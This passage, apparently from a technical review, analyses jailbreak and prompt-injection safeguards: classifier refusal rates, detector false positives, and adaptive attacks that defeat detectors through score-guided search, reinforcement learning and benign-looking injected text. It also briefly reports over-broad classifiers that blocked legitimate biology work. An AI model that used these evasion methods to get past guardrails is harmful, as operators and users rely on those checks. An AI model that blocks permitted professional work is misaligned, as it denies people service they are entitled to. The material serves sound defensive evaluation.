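| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline reduction in compute, more than 40-fold, is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the rebuilt 2025 system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a smaller guarded model, since the second-stage classifier uses the same amount of compute whichever model it protects.

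The final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Its probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so blocking everything it escalated would have led to about 110 times as many refusals. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the share of harmless queries refused can't be much higher and may be lower.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was a percentage-point increase over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and it wasn't statistically significant. Compared with the rebuilt system's 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The final system refused somewhat more often than the two designs before it, though Anthropic measured them at different times and the traffic may have changed.

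Even a rate this low can matter to an agent that makes many model calls. If refusals were independent, a harmless task with 200 calls would have a 9.5% chance of being refused at least once. But refusals probably cluster among people who work in chemistry or biology, so most users would never see one and a few would see them often.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. One success in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four, but its 95% confidence interval, from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand, includes the rebuilt 2025 system's rate of 0.019. A bounty programme can also miss what other attackers would find. The two-stage cascade's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak either, but experts working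 outside it found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Automated attacks and later changes

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies responded with mitigations specific to the attack. UK AISI acknowledges that the attack took months to develop, while Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with fewer resources. It also notes that its OpenAI accounts were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably be banned after repeated flags. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which prompt-shield's fatigue tracker does more narrowly, for a single source.

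An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares the company's automated red-teaming system with the people in its bounty programmes, using eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months. The main evidence for the January system was that people had spent hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, which is therefore a weaker guarantee than it seemed at the time.

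*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another addition, in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. The false-positive rate is 20 times the January system's refusal rate, but the flags lead to further review rather than blocking anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

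Fable 5 also shows how much a low refusal rate depends on a narrow target. Because the model was more capable in biology, Anthropic launched it with classifiers that redirected almost all biology queries to a less capable model instead of refusing them. The launch classifiers for cybersecurity were broad too, and SC Media quotes a researcher who said that even asking for secure code triggered them. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology rules to permit more harmless uses and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related redirections in testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so many professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for their research.

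*Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that software bugs can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. Anthropic later disclosed a serious gap of this kind in its August risk report, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological-weapons classifiers for about 50,000 contractors giving feedback on the models. It also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts afterwards. A review with a later Claude model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming.

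## False positives on realistic traffic

Anthropic could count refusals across a month of its own traffic, but most developers test their screens on public datasets, where attacks often make up about half of the texts. Nearly every text in ordinary traffic is harmless, so a false-positive rate that looks small in a test can produce many more false alarms than real detections.

### When attacks are rare

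Suppose a service screens 100,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A screen with the five-copy BAGEL's error rates would catch about 90 attacks. It would also flag 6.6% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or about 6,600, so only 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

In general, if π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

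The table keeps BAGEL's detection rate of 90.5% and varies the rest.

| Share of requests that are attacks | Precision at a 6.6% false-positive rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 8% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. He concluded that false alarms limit such software more than missed attacks do. The same is true here, since catching every attack would raise BAGEL's precision in the example only from 1.4% to 1.5%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate can't be higher than roughly the base rate.

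A second stage can improve precision a lot. If a judge with the error rates GPT-4o had in SCOUT's tests reviewed the flagged requests, and its errors were independent of BAGEL's, about 80 attacks and 140 false alarms would remain flagged, for a precision of 37%. BAGEL and the judge probably make some of the same errors, so the true precision would be lower.

The base rate of attacks is hard to measure when it is low. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none.

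### False alarms per task

An agent may read dozens of texts during one task. The share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^m, the same formula used for web pages, where f is the share of benign segments flagged and m is the number of segments in a task.

| Benign segments flagged | 10 segments per task | 50 segments | 200 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
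| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

A screen that flags 1% of benign segments would interrupt 39% of harmless 50-segment tasks. To interrupt only 1% of those tasks, it could flag at most about one benign segment in 5,000.

The developers of *Gate AI* capped their false-positive rate at 1% because, they say, users start to ignore or bypass a detector above about that rate. The software splits long texts into chunks and flags the whole text if any chunk reaches the threshold. Every prompt in their test fitted into one chunk, so the test doesn't show how often the system would interrupt an agent. At 1% per chunk, a harmless document of ten chunks would have a 10% chance of being flagged, as shown in the table.

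*PIShield* (2025), which introduces a competing detector, reports that DataSentinel, TaskTracker and Attention Tracker have extremely high false-positive rates on long passages from two question-answering datasets.

If false alarms cluster, as Anthropic's refusals probably do, they interrupt fewer tasks. Suppose 2% of tasks involve only a kind of document that the screen flags half the time, and the screen flags nothing else. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but the screen interrupts only about 2% of tasks.

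### Five detectors on four test sets

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a May 2026 comparison from the University of Nottingham, tests how well detectors work when operators can tolerate few false alarms. The researchers trained their own detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets and tested them on four sets.

| Test set | Attacks | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 109 | 40 |
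| Harmful requests from HarmBench, everyday instructions from Alpaca | 384 | 384 |
| Injections from a public collection, harmless look-alikes from NotInject | 339 | 339 |
| Qualifire benchmark | 1,993 | 1,993 |

The results are averages over three runs, each with a different random division of the source data. The last three test sets were the same in every run.

The simplest detector, a lexical one, counted words and pairs of adjacent words, gave rare ones more weight (a method called TF-IDF), and fed the results to a linear classifier. A semantic detector did the same with embeddings. The researchers also fine-tuned two compact language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and built a structural score from rules.

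Each detector's threshold was the one with the highest macro-F1 on held-out data from the training sources, and it stayed the same for every test set. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. The evaluation also measured how well each detector ranked the prompts, and its detection rates at 1%, 5% and 10% false positives, read from each test set's ROC curve. Reading a rate from the curve amounts to choosing the threshold after seeing the test labels, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results.

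Each cell below gives the area under the ROC curve, then the detection rate at 1% false positives.

| Detector | Same sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | NotInject look-alikes | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.90 / 28% | 0.67 / 11% | 0.92 / 23% | 0.74 / 4% |
| Embeddings | 0.93 / 51% | 0.83 / 19% | 0.65 / 1% | 0.80 / 6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 / 55% | 0.87 / 44% | 0.83 / 11% | 0.84 / 10% |
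| DeBERTa | 0.99 / 74% | 0.85 / 34% | 0.88 / 35% | 0.82 / 10% |
| RoBERTa and structural signals | 0.98 / 56% | 0.87 / 46% | 0.76 / 28% | 0.81 / 12% |

On each of the four sets, the detector with the highest macro-F1 was different from the one that caught the most attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On NotInject, for example, the word-count detector had the highest macro-F1 (0.81), but DeBERTa caught more attacks at that rate. DeBERTa's result varied widely between the three runs.

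The comparison also included LLM Guard's scanner, which was not trained for the study. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught a third of the attacks in Qualifire, more than any other detector tested on that set. On the NotInject set, it flagged one of the 339 prompts.

These training sets are small, so better data would probably raise the detection rates. The HarmBench test uses plainly harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how well the detectors catch injection.

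### How a high ROC area can hide a poor screen

The area under the ROC curve can be misleading. Suppose a detector scores 2% of benign texts above every attack and the rest below every attack. A random attack then outscores a random benign text 98% of the time, so the area is 0.98. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold falls within that top 2% of benign texts, above every attack, so the detector catches no attacks.

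Detector B scores 60% of attacks above every benign text and scores the other 40% no differently from benign text. Its area under the ROC curve is only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but it catches 60% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so an operator who compared detectors by area would choose the wrong one.

The Nottingham researchers suggest that poor calibration explains much of the gap between ranking and detection at strict settings. If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of the texts it gives a probability of 0.8 are attacks. They recommend trying temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number. This can't improve the detection rates in the table, because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the texts, which temperature scaling doesn't change. Better calibration might help an operator choose a threshold for new traffic, but catching more attacks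 at a 1% false positive rate requires a detector that ranks the most suspicious benign texts lower.

### What structural signals added

The structural score adds points for signs of an attempt to change who is in charge, such as overriding earlier instructions (3.6 points) or assigning the model a new role (1.2 points). It subtracts points when a text seems to discuss such attacks for research or teaching. A small second model, trained on these signals and RoBERTa's output, combines the two.

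At a 1% false-positive rate, the combination caught about 8 more of the 384 HarmBench attacks than RoBERTa alone, and about 35 more of the 1,993 Qualifire attacks. On the NotInject set it caught about 57 more of 339, but this gain is less reliable than it looks. RoBERTa's detection rate there had a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, and at a 10% false-positive rate the combination did slightly worse than RoBERTa alone. When the second model received only the total score instead of the separate signals, the gain at 1% disappeared.

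Adding yes-or-no flags for wording typical of attacks made the word-count detector worse. Its detection rate on the NotInject set fell from 23% to 1%, and its ROC area fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The flags raised the scores of harmless text that resembles attacks, which the detector needed to rank low.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject to measure how often detectors mistake vocabulary for intent. They constructed it in four steps.

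1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of benign prompts, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the injections.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant words, then three people with security expertise rated the rest. This left 113 trigger words.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three trigger words.
4. The model and human reviewers checked that the sentences were harmless.

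The result is 339 prompts, 113 for each number of trigger words. They include everyday questions, technical questions, creative tasks and prompts in several languages. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning about some code. ProtectAI v2 wrongly labels the question an injection, and its attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each word, are concentrated on "ignore".

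All four open-source prompt detectors that Li and Liu tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of the prompts in NotInject. Llama Guard 3 and a commercial product from Lakera flagged far fewer but missed many attacks.

Some detectors raise more false alarms as the number of trigger words increases. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite detector's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, but it also missed most attacks in the BAGEL comparison, so it probably raised none because it flags very little.

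Li and Liu's detector, InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, is a DeBERTa classifier with an extra training step. The developers first trained it the ordinary way on about 77,000 texts, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts from random combinations of the flagged tokens, and the developers added these to the training data.

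PIGuard's average accuracy on benign texts, attacks and NotInject was over 83%, about 31% higher than that of the next best open-source detector and close to GPT-4o's. The developers didn't train it on NotInject, but they generated the extra training texts with the same model and prompt template, and also included one to three suspicious words in each text. The improvement on NotInject may therefore overstate how well the method works on human-written texts that look like attacks but are harmless.

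### Detection at one false alarm in a thousand

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) gave PIGuard and other detectors a harder test, comparing them at false-positive rates as low as 0.05%. Their benchmark mixes chat messages with the structured inputs that applications send to a model. They treat all the chat messages as benign, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves, and leave out jailbreaks. They also leave out tool calls and long conversations, so the results apply only partly to agents.

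The PromptShield detector is a language model fine-tuned on 20,000 examples from other datasets. The large version is based on Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller one on DeBERTa.

| Detector | ROC area | Detection at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard (as InjecGuard) | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
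| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, Llama | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Among the older detectors, Prompt Guard had the largest area under the ROC curve, but PIGuard caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield caught none at 0.05% because no usable threshold gave so low a false positive rate. Prompt Guard's detection rate at 1% false positives was far below the 71% that Meta had reported from its own evaluation.

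More training data improved detection at a 1% false positive rate much more than it improved the ROC area. When the Llama version's training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 examples, its ROC area rose from 0.981 to 0.998, while the share of attacks it caught at that false positive rate rose from 62% to 95%.

The base-rate example assumed that a screen could cut its false alarms to 0.1% and still catch 90% of attacks. PromptShield's measured rates show what the stricter setting actually costs. On 100,000 requests with 100 attacks, the Llama version would do this:

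| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 50 | 49% |

An operator who blocks flagged requests might accept the third row. One who sends them to a judge for a second check could use the first row, since the judge can easily process about 1,100 requests a day.

Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they used to measure detection, which they acknowledge was a mistake. They recommend that future studies use separate validation data.

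### Why a threshold fails on new traffic

With a threshold set on curated instructions, MTK flagged too many real chatbot prompts. This can happen when benign texts score higher in one dataset than in another. Suppose benign scores in one dataset follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If benign texts in another dataset score 1 point higher on average, the same threshold flags 9%. If attacks also score 1 point higher, the ROC area doesn't change, so the operator can't detect the problem from it.

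*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured this with Prompt Guard 2, the model that BAGEL's copies start from. The threshold was the same in every row.

| Test set | Benign texts flagged | Attacks caught | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 1.0% | 47% | 0.942 |
| Indirect injections with harmful aims | 14.5% | 78% | 0.894 |
| Jailbreaks | 16.6% | 99% | 0.993 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 19.2% | – | – |

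On the jailbreak set, the detector scored almost every attack higher than almost every benign text, yet it flagged one benign text in six. A higher threshold would have removed most of those false alarms while missing few additional attacks. On direct injections, the detector already missed more than half of the attacks, and a higher threshold would make it miss more. An operator whose traffic includes both may need a separate threshold for each source of text.

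PromptShield's thresholds transferred better. Jacob and colleagues set them on application inputs and then tested them on chat messages. A threshold set to flag 0.05% of benign texts flagged 0.06% of chat messages, and one set to flag 1% flagged 1.6%. When they trained the detector without chat data, the rates were 0.32% and 2.2%. However, training on chat data lowered detection on application inputs from 71% to 54% at the strictest setting. An operator who screens only tool results and documents might do better with the detector trained without chat data.

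A change of format can be enough to cause false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) took 333 benign prompts and 333 injections and presented each in three new forms: inside the kind of structured data that tools return, surrounded by other text, or after an official-looking introduction. The main effect was more false alarms, which the benchmark's developers attribute to links between formatting and attacks that detectors had learned in training. Agents read a lot of structured data, so an operator who sets a threshold on chat messages may get a surprise when the agent starts calling tools. (Nobody independently checked that the new forms left the labels correct, and an official-looking introduction is the change most likely to make a benign prompt resemble a real attack.)

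### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

The tools in the BAGEL comparison ran at different false-positive rates. *Gate AI* avoids this problem by adjusting its system's threshold for each comparison. If a competitor reported a 3% false-positive rate on a dataset, the developers find the threshold at which their system also flags 3% of that dataset's benign texts, then compare F1. For their headline results, they instead use one threshold for all 16 datasets, so they can't tune it to each one.

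The developers partly acknowledge the limits of this matching. They choose each matched threshold on the same texts they then score, which makes their system look slightly better than it is. Where a competitor published no false-positive rate, they assume 1%, so those comparisons aren't truly matched. They also take competitors' results from other publications instead of running the products themselves, so some of the differences could come from different versions of a dataset.

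Here too, differences between thresholds barely show in F1. The best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across five rounds of training, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. The developers describe these thresholds as tightly clustered.

Flagging every sample in Gate AI's test set gives a published F1 of 84%, which implies that about 73% of the samples are attacks. When set to a 1% false-positive rate, Gate AI has an F1 of 97.4%, which implies that it detects about 95% of attacks. If one request in a thousand were an attack, about 9% of the requests it flagged would be attacks, the same precision as PromptShield's at that false-positive rate.

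### How many benign texts a test needs

The 15 harmless prompts in prompt-shield's headline test were too few to measure a false-positive rate, and even 100 can't confirm a rate of 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent benign texts is (1 − p)^n. For n = 100, this is 5% when p is 2.95%, so a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 texts may still have a true rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A detector with a true rate of 1% would raise none 37% of the time.

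The 95% limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives the smallest test that could support a given claim.

| Claim | Benign texts needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| At most 1% | 299 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 |
| At most 0.02% | about 15,000 |

One false alarm raises the first requirement to about 470. The texts also have to be independent. Three thousand issues of the same newsletter are little better than one, because a detector that accepts the first will probably accept the rest.

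The same limit applies when an operator uses benign texts to set a threshold. If the threshold is just above the highest score among 100 benign texts, the expected false-positive rate on similar traffic is about 1%, but the actual rate could be 3% if the sample was unlucky.

Several of the results above rest on samples that are too small by this standard. In the Nottingham comparison, the test set from the training sources had only 40 benign prompts, so "1% false positives" means no false positives there, and the true rate could still be as high as 7%. On the NotInject set, the 1% setting allows three false alarms, and a few unusual prompts could change the detection rate considerably. Even no false alarms on all 339 NotInject prompts would support only a claim that the true rate is below about 0.9%. PromptShield's benchmark is much larger, with about 24,000 texts, but a 0.05% rate still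 means at most 12 false alarms.

Operators can measure false-positive rates better than researchers can, because they have plenty of real traffic and most of it is harmless. They can run a screen as a shadow deployment for a day, as Anthropic did for a month, and count the flags. When attacks are rare, the share of all texts flagged is close to the false-positive rate, so operators can estimate that rate without labeling any texts. In the example with BAGEL's error rates, the screen would flag 6.7% of requests, compared with a true false-positive rate of 6.6%. This estimate becomes unreliable once the false-positive rate is as low as the base rate, because many of the flags are then correct. But the screen then raises only about 190 flags a day, few enough for a person to read them all.

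## The Attacker Moves Second, a test with adaptive attackers

An operator can estimate a screen's false-positive rate from a day of ordinary traffic. Its detection rate is harder to estimate, because an attacker who fails can change the text and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied such adaptive attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded in about 90% of cases or more against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

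Four of the twelve defenses are detectors that could be part of a screen: ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Two more, DataSentinel and MELON, detect injections by checking how a language model behaves when it reads the text. The other six change the agent's prompt or how its model is trained.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a fixed collection of attacks, usually written before the defence existed, and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker targets the particular defence and learns from each failure. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a loop: propose some texts, score them by how the defended system responds, select the most promising, and update the method that proposes the next ones. Either a person or a program can follow this loop. In their search attack, for example, a language model revises the best earlier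 attempts.

The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same system. AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks, comes with a stock attack template. In 80 scenarios with an agent built on GPT-5 Mini and no added defence, this template never worked, while the search attack worked in 75% of the scenarios.

A single successful adaptive attack proves that a defence can be broken, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was unskilled or gave up early. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and that developers should try as hard as possible to break their own defences.

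Researchers in image recognition had already learned this from adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such images and showed that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. An attacker facing a screened agent similarly has to fool both the agent and the detectors that screen its inputs.

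### What the attacker knows and sees

The study defines three levels of access to a model or detector.

| Access | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| White-box | The parameters, internal states and gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output |
| Black-box with scores | The probability of each possible label or word, for any text submitted |
| Black-box, output only | The final verdict or reply |

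In the search attacks on the four detectors, the attacker saw the agent's response and the detector's score and verdict after every attempt. This corresponds to the middle level. The search stopped after 800 queries per scenario.

The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing power. They follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a secure system should withstand an attacker who knows how it works. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way a good cipher is. Their results therefore show whether a defence can be broken, but give only a rough idea of how much effort a real attacker would need.

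### Results for the four detectors

The table shows the results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Detector | Stock attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
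| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed. The figures for ProtectAI v2 also exclude some of the attacker's goals, because the detector misclassified the targeted secret as an attack and removed it.

PIGuard held up best, but the search still succeeded against it in 71% of the 80 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 80%, so PIGuard's lead over the others is probably real. The agent's own model also affected the success rates. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 49% of scenarios against PIGuard and 56% against Model Armor, but in 75% against Prompt Guard 2 and 81% against ProtectAI v2. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates, although they didn't test that.

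The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring instead of the defence, as happened in one of their tests.

### Utility in place of false-positive rates

Nasr and colleagues write that the detectors already flag more benign text than other defences do, and cite an appendix table. That table lists utility, the share of user tasks the agent completed, but no false-positive rates.

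Utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes, still distinguishes the screens. The percentages all match whole numbers out of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. On that basis, the Gemini agent completed 72 tasks with no screen, 70 with Prompt Guard 2, 57 with Model Armor and 38 with either ProtectAI v2 or PIGuard. An operator would be unlikely to accept either of the last two, since each stopped nearly half of the agent's useful work.

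*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these detectors directly, ProtectAI v2, and found that it flagged 28.4% of clean tool results in AgentDojo. If its errors were independent, a task with two harmless tool results would have a 49% chance of at least one false alarm. With the detector in place, the Gemini agent failed 47% of the tasks it could complete without it, which is at least consistent with that estimate.

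PIGuard's loss is more surprising, because its developers trained it to avoid false alarms. *PIShield* found that PIGuard flagged only 0.7% of clean text on average across six collections. The format of tool results may explain the difference. PIGuard's better resistance to attack may also come partly from flagging so much. Nasr and colleagues say it's unclear whether the more resistant detectors would still resist attacks as well at an acceptable false-positive rate.

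### Little data on combined guardrails

"The Attacker Moves Second" concludes that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem, and says the attacks got past every detector "even when multiple guardrails are combined". This is its most important claim for anyone building an ensemble, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers tested each defence in isolation, according to the introduction, and no published result comes from two detectors running together.

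The closest results combine a detector with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections.

| Defence | Search attack succeeded | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 100% | 14 |
| PIGuard alone | 61% | 45 |
| MetaSecAlign alone | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign and Prompt Guard 2 | 95% | 53.5 |
| MetaSecAlign and ProtectAI v2 | 94% | 61 |
| MetaSecAlign and Model Armor | 82% | 70 |
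| MetaSecAlign and PIGuard | 64% | 93 |

Adding MetaSecAlign to PIGuard as a second defence doubled the number of queries the attacker needed but didn't reduce the attacker's success.

The results for separate detectors don't show whether the search would beat a combined screen. With the Gemini agent, it succeeded in 71% of scenarios against PIGuard, 94% against Prompt Guard 2 and 90% against Model Armor, so it must have beaten all three in at least 55% (71 + 94 + 90 − 200). But it may have used a different text against each detector, and a single text would have to get past all three in a combined screen.

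The claim may still be right, because an adaptive attacker can treat a combined screen as one system and use feedback from every part of it. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers shows that this can work against more than one classifier, though the goal there was to jailbreak the model.

### The human competition

More than 500 people also attacked agents in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote text that the software placed in a tool result, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers didn't tell them the name of the model or whether a defence was present. Participants learned whether each attack had worked, but unlike the search attack, they didn't receive a detector's score.

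Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, participants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, since it sets a large group against a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as successful as a skilled individual.

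The published success rates per submission are hard to interpret. With one Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against an agent protected by Prompt Guard 2, compared with 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so people who had already succeeded probably kept submitting shorter versions, which would raise the rate. The detailed results also cover only two of the four detectors, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2.

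In image recognition, simple programs had long been better than people at finding attacks. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite for language models and recommend that developers make it easy for people to attack a new defence by hand.

### Attacks that read like ordinary business text

Many of the successful attack texts were not obviously harmful and made no visible attempt to override the user's request. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector can't flag such text, especially out of context, without also flagging much more text that is benign.

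Suppose 3% of the harmless texts that an agent reads are routine requests to do something, and an attacker can write an injection that no detector can distinguish from them. A screen that catches the injection must then flag at least 3% of harmless texts. If the agent reads 50 texts per task and false alarms are independent, the screen will interrupt at least 78% of harmless tasks. Adding detectors that read the same text doesn't help, because the text doesn't show whether the user wants the action.

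A judge that knows the user's request has some of this information. Shi and colleagues suggest a judge can look for instructions that don't fit the user's task. This works less well when the attacker's instruction is closely related to that task. *PIShield* gives the example of an injection that only tells the model to answer the user's question incorrectly.

Some agents avoid the problem by choosing their actions before they read any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of the study because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of its scenarios. The designs suit only tasks whose steps don't depend on what the agent reads.

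### DataSentinel and MELON

DataSentinel's developers had already tested it against some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none of them. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks against it. The attacking model received a description of the defence and the system's replies. Its score rose as the agent's model got closer to giving the attacker's answer and as the detector got closer to repeating its secret string. The attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample.

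The attack bypassed DataSentinel in every case. The protected model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The test covered only two simple tasks, judging the tone of a text and recognising spam, and didn't involve an agent with tools.

The attack did badly at first. Midway through training, the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked, and then improved quickly. If the researchers had stopped early, they might have concluded that DataSentinel was robust.

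MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags the content if the agent makes the same tool call again. Against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios even without information about MELON, and in 95% with full details.

### Three defences that passed their developers' tests

Other developers report that their defences withstood adaptive attackers. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these defences, a jailbreak detector. It compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks, then has a language model check the prompt against summaries of attack strategies. A second component checks the model's reply.

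| Defence | What the attacker knew and saw | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | How often attacks succeeded, and on which tasks | No query budget given | 2.3% of injected texts missed, 0.3% of attacks succeeded |
| PIShield | Everything, including gradients | 100 optimisation steps on each of 400 samples | 0% to 2% missed |
| GuardrailAgent | How the library search works | Repeated rewording by a small language model | Detection stayed high |

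Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a program that several of them had developed. It generates attack templates, keeps those that succeed and varies them. They ran it once against an unprotected agent and once against an agent with PromptArmor, then tested the best five templates from each run. GPT-4.1 was both the agent's model and the judge.

| Templates developed against | Success with no defence | Success with PromptArmor | Injected texts PromptArmor missed |
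|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 70.5% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Agent with PromptArmor | 37.0% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

PromptArmor missed fewer templates from the second set than from the first, so the program seems to have learned very little about evading it. Perhaps PromptArmor is hard to evade, or perhaps the program had nothing to learn from because nearly every attempt failed. Nasr and colleagues warn that a search becomes little better than guessing when feedback consists only of success or failure, so their own search also used written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. Their attacker also wrote a text for each scenario, while AgentVigil looked for templates that work across many scenarios.

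Fixed attacks in other tests got past PromptArmor much more often. It caught only 28% of the text attacks in WAInjectBench, and *PIShield* reports that it missed an average of 46% of injections across eight collections, and 93% of those placed in exam questions. The judge model and the attacks differed between these tests, but if fixed attacks can get past PromptArmor that often, the 0.3% probably reflects AgentVigil and AgentDojo more than PromptArmor's general resistance.

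PIShield is a linear classifier on one layer of a language model's activations. Its developers gave the attacker full access to the classifier and to both language models. The attacker changed the injected text p to minimise

loss = −log(1 − h(p)) + λ · L(p)

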